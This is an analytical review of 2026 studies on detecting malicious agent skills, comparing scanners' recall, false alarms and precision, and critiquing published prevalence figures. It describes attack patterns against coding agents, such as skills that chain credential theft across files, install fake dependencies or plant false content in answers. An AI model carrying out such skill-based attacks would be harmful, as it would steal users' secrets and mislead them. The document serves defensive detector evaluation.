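*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors using 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. Of the malicious skills, 703 came from public registries and archives, and 27 came from the test suites of existing scanners. A language model wrote the other 3,214 by adding known kinds of attack to legitimate skills. Some attacks were in code, some in written instructions, and some needed both.

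Each generated skill had to pass a test before it entered the benchmark:

1. The researchers loaded the skill into a coding agent in an isolated container and made a request that matched the skill's advertised purpose.
2. Monitoring software recorded the files, programs and network connections involved, for up to six minutes.
3. A program searched the record for signs of the intended attack, such as contact with a particular address. For attacks in instructions, it searched the agent's answer.
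4. A language model judged the same evidence and gave a confidence from 0 to 1.
5. The skill passed if the program found a match or the model's confidence reached 0.7. Otherwise the generator received feedback and could try again, up to a limit.

Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed. The pass rate was 94.5% for attacks in code but 75.8% for attacks in instructions. Two researchers then checked a sample of 300 and agreed with every label.

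This is better evidence than an untested label, but "verified" is weaker for instructions than for code. Malicious code leaves a record of what it did, but for instructions the researchers relied mainly on the model's judgement. They also accepted a skill if the agent noticed the malicious instruction and refused it, so some of these skills contain attacks that failed. The benchmark also leaves out code that did not run in the container, so it can't show how well detectors find attacks that wait for a particular date or codeword.

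The benign skills were the most downloaded ones on ClawHub that had passed the registry's own screening. Guo and colleagues chose popular skills because wrongly blocking them would affect the most people.

### High scores and many false alarms

The researchers tested 12 detector set-ups designed or adapted for skills. Two of the scanners count twice because they were tested both with and without a language model. The table shows five of the 12, plus Attention Tracker, a tool built to find prompt injection in other kinds of text. The last column applies the formula above, assuming that 0.16% of skills are malicious and the error rates stay the same.

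| Detector | Recall | Benign skills flagged, of 4,000 | F1 | Precision if 0.16% are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with model | 98.4% | 937 | 88.6% | 0.7% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 620 | 85.6% | 0.9% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with model | 92.7% | 1,465 | 80.7% | 0.4% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 82 | 43.8% | 2.2% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 | 35.5% | 25.7% |
| Attention Tracker | 100.0% | 4,000 | 66.4% | 0.16% |

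Sentry's scanner had the best F1 score, but it flagged nearly a quarter of the benign skills. In the registry of 100,000 skills, it would catch 157 of the 160 malicious ones and flag about 23,400 harmless ones. Popular skills may be harder than most to recognize as harmless, since many of them install software or use access keys for legitimate reasons. Even so, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 150 times lower for half of the flags to be correct.

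VirusTotal looks best in the last column, partly because of how the researchers chose the benign skills. ClawHub already screens its skills with VirusTotal, so the sample probably excluded many that VirusTotal would have flagged. There were also only four false alarms, so a few mislabelled skills would change the result considerably.

The F1 scores depend on the benchmark being about half malicious. Attention Tracker flagged every skill, so it did nothing to separate malicious skills from safe ones, yet its F1 was higher than those of eight of the 12 set-ups for skills. Anyone choosing a detector for a real registry should ask for its recall and false-alarm rate separately, then use them to calculate its precision for the share of malicious skills they expect.

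### Malicious code and malicious instructions

Most of the detectors found harmful code more often than harmful instructions, according to the recall figures that Guo and colleagues report by attack type. The published totals add up only if these figures cover the generated skills alone.

| Detector | Code | Instructions | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with model | 99.8% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
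| AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2% | 74.8% | 99.1% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with model | 96.5% | 83.1% | 98.9% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | 46.9% | 18.7% | 72.0% |

In *MalSkillBench*, Sentry's scanner had 98.4% recall across all the malicious skills and lost only about two percentage points on instructions, while the other detectors' recall fell sharply. The abstract instead gives 98.4% as the strongest detector's recall on code and states that this detector "collapses" on instructions.

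Their weakest results were for skills that put false or biased content into the agent's answers, such as the skill that reported no malaria in Nigeria. AI-Infra-Guard caught 35.8% of these, and Cisco's scanner, with its model, caught 32.1%. Legitimate skills also tell the agent what to write, so the detector has to judge whether an instruction suits the task.

It isn't clear how much of Sentry's lead comes from the scanner itself. Sentry ran on a Claude model, while AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's scanner ran on one from OpenAI. To separate the scanner's effect from the model's, someone would have to run all three scanners on the same model.

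### Borrowing tools made for other jobs

Guo and colleagues also tried 11 tools not made for skills. Five look for malicious software packages and six defend against prompt injection. DataSentinel, one of the six, caught 99.7% of the malicious skills but also flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 benign ones. Llama Guard 3 raised six false alarms but caught only 12.9% of the malicious skills. Attention Tracker failed, which supports the point by Etteib and colleagues that tools of its kind don't work on a file made of instructions.

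Combining the borrowed tools did not solve the problem. When a flag from either of two tools was enough, the false alarms added up, and when both had to flag a skill, most pairs missed nearly everything. The researchers then added two borrowed tools to one of the better skill scanners and required all three to flag a skill. This cut false alarms to 1.2–1.6% of benign skills but reduced recall to about 36%.

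They count this as a failure, and it is one by F1 score. At a base rate of 0.16%, however, flagging only the skills that all three tools agree on would give a precision of about 4%, several times that of Sentry's scanner alone. A registry with few reviewers might start with those skills, as long as it doesn't treat the rest as safe.

### Why testing only on known malicious skills misleads

Testing detectors only on real attacks, without generated skills, would cover little variety because the real attacks people have found are very alike. Two accounts published 569 (81%) of the 703 skills that Guo and colleagues collected from the wild. In 607 of the 703, the creator told the user or agent to install a fake piece of required software first.

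VirusTotal is good at recognising this kind of attack. It caught 87.9% of the 703 wild skills but only 21.6% of all the malicious skills in the benchmark, including the wild ones. The study's counts imply that it caught only about 7% of the malicious skills that did not come from the wild.

Even among the wild skills, it worked well on only some kinds of attack. It caught 99.3% of the 609 skills that delivered malware, but only 9.1% of the 33 that stole credentials and 16.7% of the 18 that sent out other data. The overall figure alone would make it look like a good general detector.

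How researchers find wild samples may add to the effect. Guo and colleagues started from public disclosures, including those of security companies, then looked for more skills by the same accounts. This method is more likely to collect attacks that existing scanners recognise than attacks that nobody has noticed.

The full benchmark doesn't reflect the real mix of attacks either. Its generated skills cover 108 combinations of attack type, behaviour and hiding place in roughly equal numbers, while attackers favour some combinations over others. Overall recall is the average of the recall on each kind of attack, weighted by how common that kind is in the sample. A registry should therefore look at the recall for each kind and give most weight to the attacks it expects. It should also count near-identical skills as one case, because a detector that recognises one copy of a template will recognise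 the others.

### How MalSkills connects the parts of a skill

The detectors above often fail because they can't determine how one action in a skill relates to another. In *MALSKILLS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a detector designed to reconstruct those relations (they are a different team from the one that tested hidden comments). Their method, which they call neuro-symbolic, combines fixed rules with a language model.

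Their example is a skill for fixing remote-access problems. Its main file tells the agent to bundle diagnostic information. A settings file adds the user's cloud credentials to the bundle and names a server, and a script uploads the bundle there. A reviewer who saw only one of these files might well consider it routine. The theft becomes clear once someone follows the credentials from one file to the next, which MalSkills does in three stages.

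**Finding sensitive operations.** A program applies 2,665 rules to the code and settings, looking for actions such as running a command, reading a file, contacting a server or installing software. The rules cover ten programming languages. A language model then looks for actions that the rules miss, including any described in ordinary prose. It must report the type, line number and confidence for each one, without yet judging whether the skill is malicious. If the model repeatedly finds a new pattern, another component turns it into a rule, which the system checks on separate data before adding.

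**Building a graph.** The system next works out what each operation acts on and records this in a graph, a network of linked points. The points represent files, operations, the objects that operations use, and the data in those objects. Links show which file contains an operation, which objects it uses, and where data may flow. In the example, a chain of links runs from the credentials file, through the bundle, to the upload. Ordinary program analysis can trace such chains in Python, JavaScript, Java and Go. The model fills gaps, for instance by recognising that a variable called "token" and a mention of an "API key" refer to the same secret.

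Rules search the graph for chains that match known attacks. A skill that reads a secret and contacts a server matches only if the secret flows into what the skill sends. The model then receives a summary of the relevant part of the graph, along with any matches, and judges whether the chain makes sense for the skill. It can also flag a suspicious chain that no rule describes.

### Scores on a separate benchmark

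The researchers tested MalSkills on their own benchmark, MalSkillsBench, which contains 100 malicious and 100 benign skills. Despite the similar name, it has no connection with the much larger MalSkillBench. Guo and colleagues did not test MalSkills, so these studies don't show whether it would beat Sentry's scanner.

For the malicious half, Wang and colleagues recovered 597 publicly reported skills from ClawHub's archive. Only 100 were left after they removed exact copies. The benign half consisted of popular skills from ClawHub.

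| Detector | Malicious skills caught | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSkills | 92 | 5 | 0.93 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 93 | 22 | 0.88 |
| Caterpillar | 82 | 40 | 0.74 |
| Skill-Sec-Scan | 40 | 50 | 0.42 |
| Scanner from the 98,380-skill study | 9 | 10 | 0.15 |
| Nova-Proximity | 4 | 25 | 0.06 |

Cisco's scanner caught one more malicious skill than MalSkills, so MalSkills' advantage is its low number of false alarms. The false-alarm rate of five in 100 is a rough estimate, and the true rate on skills like these could be from about 2% to 11%.

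The scanner from the 98,380-skill study did badly, though Liu and colleagues had built it for research and had people make the final decision. Wang and colleagues also tried to recheck the 157 malicious skills from that study. They could retrieve only 57, and the public version of the scanner detected six of those. Outsiders can no longer easily reproduce the 0.16% figure, though the 51 undetected skills were not necessarily harmless.

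The researchers next removed parts of MalSkills to see which ones mattered. Without the rules for finding operations, it caught only 27 malicious skills. Without the model's final judgement, it raised 49 false alarms instead of five. Without the model in the first stage, it caught one fewer malicious skill, and removing the rules from the last stage changed nothing. A simpler system that used rules to find the operations and a model to judge them would have done almost as well on this benchmark. Wang and colleagues argue that the other parts should help with subtler attacks and reduce costs, but testing on known attacks can't show whether they help with subtler ones.

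MalSkills' F1 score also depended on the model it used. The score was 0.93 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the default, and ranged from 0.76 to 0.87 with four other models. Results for any scanner of this kind therefore apply only to the model tested, and a registry that changes the model needs to test again.

### The open test

Wang and colleagues then ran MalSkills on 150,108 skills from seven registries, and it flagged 620. Two of the researchers reviewed each flagged skill separately, with a third settling disagreements, and they confirmed 400 as malicious. That is a precision of 64.5%, compared with 95% on the benchmark. The registries had not yet responded to the researchers' reports when the paper was published.

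They attribute the drop to the rarity of malicious skills, which is certainly part of it. But the drop would have been much larger if MalSkills had flagged 5% of harmless skills, as it did on the benchmark. That would have produced about 7,500 false alarms, whereas MalSkills raised 220, or 0.15% of harmless skills. The popular skills in the benchmark may have been unusually hard to recognize as harmless. If so, that is also a reason to treat the last column of the MalSkillBench table as pessimistic.

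The same tool's precision varied widely between registries, so a figure from one registry doesn't reliably predict precision on another. Reviewers confirmed 230 of 252 flagged skills (91%) on ClawHub, but only 25 of 97 (26%) on Skills Directory. The two registries supplied similar numbers of skills, but confirmed malicious ones were about eight times as common on ClawHub. Skills Directory also had more false alarms, with 72 compared with 22 on ClawHub.

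The open test can't measure recall, because nobody knows how many malicious skills MalSkills missed. It does show that existing checks let many through, since the researchers found 262 of the 400 on ClawHub, Skills.sh and Skills Directory, which all claim to screen their skills.

### Why published rates run from 0.16% to 77.86%

The highest published rate of bad agents is almost 500 times the lowest. The studies covered different platforms, but they also differed in how they chose their samples and what they counted.

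| Rate | Study | Sample | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills | Suspicious behaviour when run, confirmed by two people |
| 0.27% | Shen and colleagues | 755,297 GPTs | A forbidden purpose that the listing revealed, confirmed by two people |
| 0.27% | Wang and colleagues | 150,108 skills | Skills flagged by MalSkills and confirmed by people |
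| 3.19% | Hou and colleagues | 22,961 GPTs with extracted instructions | Harmful content according to a model and a word list |
| 27.91% | Hou and colleagues | 57,317 agents with readable instructions | The same |
| 49.8% | Ogundoyin and colleagues | 1,500 medical GPTs | A violation according to a model that read the listing |
| 58.7% | Rodriguez and colleagues | 782 GPTs found by keyword | At least one rule-breaking answer out of five |
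| 77.86% | Hou and colleagues | 11,462 FlowGPT agents marked as adult content | Malicious intent detected in the instructions |

The first three rates are low partly because people confirmed every case. They are best read as minimums because each study began with an automatic screen that could miss cases. Two of the rates are 0.27%, but this is a coincidence, since Shen and colleagues counted GPTs whose purpose was more or less openly stated, and Wang and colleagues counted skills that mostly stole data.

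The 58.7% figure measures how GPTs respond when someone invites them to break a rule. Most of that behaviour came from the underlying model. Of the GPTs that Rodriguez and colleagues compared with GPT-4, only 4.9% broke a rule where GPT-4 did not. The 58.7% figure is relevant to a platform that wants to stop bad answers from those GPTs, but 4.9% is closer to the share of GPTs whose creators made the behaviour worse.

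The figure has also been repeated without its context. OECD's *Over Half of Custom ChatGPT Assistants Violate OpenAI Policies, Study Finds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, applies it to custom ChatGPT assistants in general, but the researchers had searched for GPTs in three areas where they expected violations.

### When a model decides what the creator intended

The 49.8% and 77.86% figures come from automated readings of text and depend heavily on the definition of a violation. Ogundoyin and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the name, description and opening questions of each medical GPT, along with rules about health consultations, scams, privacy and illegal activity, and the model returned a risk score. Shen and colleagues had read the same parts of the listing but left out health advice. A GPT that offers to check symptoms could therefore count as a violation in one study but not the other.

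Ogundoyin and colleagues set their cut-off at 0.45, the boundary produced by a method that sorts scores into two groups. The method produces two groups whether or not either breaks the rules, so people need to check the boundary. When the researchers had this done, people agreed with the automatic result in roughly nine cases out of ten. But the people checking applied the same strict reading of the policy as the model, so their agreement doesn't show that OpenAI would have read it that way.

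The sample also pushes the rate up because it over-represents heavily used GPTs. It included the 1,000 most used medical GPTs, of which 54.3% exceeded the cut-off, but only 250 each from the middle and bottom of the usage range, where the rates were 48.0% and 33.6%. If the rate for all GPTs outside the top 1,000 was between those two figures, the share for all 6,233 medical GPTs would be between 37% and 49%.

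Hou and colleagues used two methods to look for malicious intent in an agent's instructions. In the first, a small language model scored the instructions in 14 categories, including sexual content, violence and profanity, and flagged the agent if the scores added up to 0.6 or more. An agent that scored only 0.05 in every category would be flagged. The second method flagged instructions containing at least two words from a list of 31,783. The most common matches included "intimate", "love", "violent" and "offensive", so a rule telling an agent never to be violent or offensive could get the agent flagged.

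Hou and colleagues reduced such errors by counting only agents that both methods flagged, which gave 15,996, or 27.91%. Counting agents that either method flagged would have given 54.9%. The rate varied even more by store, and was about 17 times as high on FlowGPT as on the GPT Store.

The 77.86% comes from an even narrower group. Hou and colleagues examined FlowGPT agents that creators had marked as adult content, which the platform allows, and whose instructions were public. A detector that treats sexual language as a sign of malicious intent will flag most of these agents. Because their creators disclosed both the content and the instructions, the figure is almost no help in estimating how many creators hide a forbidden purpose. The researchers cited it as a reason to worry about agents with undisclosed instructions, but they did not measure those.

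### Counts from companies that sell security

Security companies have produced some of the most widely repeated counts. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) report on a scan of 3,984 skills by their employer, Snyk. They confirmed by hand that 76 (1.9%) were malicious. They had no time to review everything the scanner flagged, so the true number was probably higher. But they counted copies under a new name or author as separate skills, and one party had made more than 40 from the same pattern.

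The scanner found at least one critical issue in 534 skills (13.4%) and at least one issue of another severity in 1,467 (36.8%). Many of these issues are risks rather than attacks. For example, the scanner flags a skill that reads public web pages because someone could plant instructions on those pages.

Snyk (2026) dropped this distinction in the headline of its own announcement, which advertised "1467 Malicious Payloads", about 19 times the number its researchers had confirmed. Snyk also put prompt injection at 36%, although the technical report gives 2.6% for ClawHub. Wang and colleagues then repeated the 1,467 figure in the research literature as a count of malicious payloads.

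Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also report that their critical-level detectors caught 90–100% of the confirmed malicious skills and raised no false alarms on 100 popular ones. The detection rate is circular, because the researchers had found those malicious skills by reviewing what the scanner flagged. The absence of false alarms in a sample of 100 is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which could mean more than 100 harmless skills wrongly flagged in a scan of this size. When Guo and colleagues tested Snyk Agent Scan on samples that others had assembled, it caught 77.2% of the wild skills and 28.7% of the full malicious set. The two tests may have used different versions or settings.

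Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports that ESET, which sells antivirus software, examined a much larger collection of 900,000 skills in public repositories. During the first half of 2026, the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000, and the number it considered suspicious rose from around 10,000 to over 25,000. If the later counts cover the whole collection, ESET flagged about 0.3% of the skills as malicious and 2.8% as suspicious.

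The fivefold rise could have happened even if the share of bad skills stayed the same, because registries were growing quickly and a company finds more bad skills when it scans more of them or improves its scanner. To show that the rate changed, ESET would have to report how many skills it examined at each date.

Both companies gain customers when people worry about malicious skills, and Snyk's technical report recommends Snyk's own scanner. This is a reason to check their definitions, but not to dismiss their findings. Snyk named several of the skills it had confirmed, so other researchers could examine them. A count of "suspicious" skills is much harder for outsiders to check when it comes without published samples or criteria.
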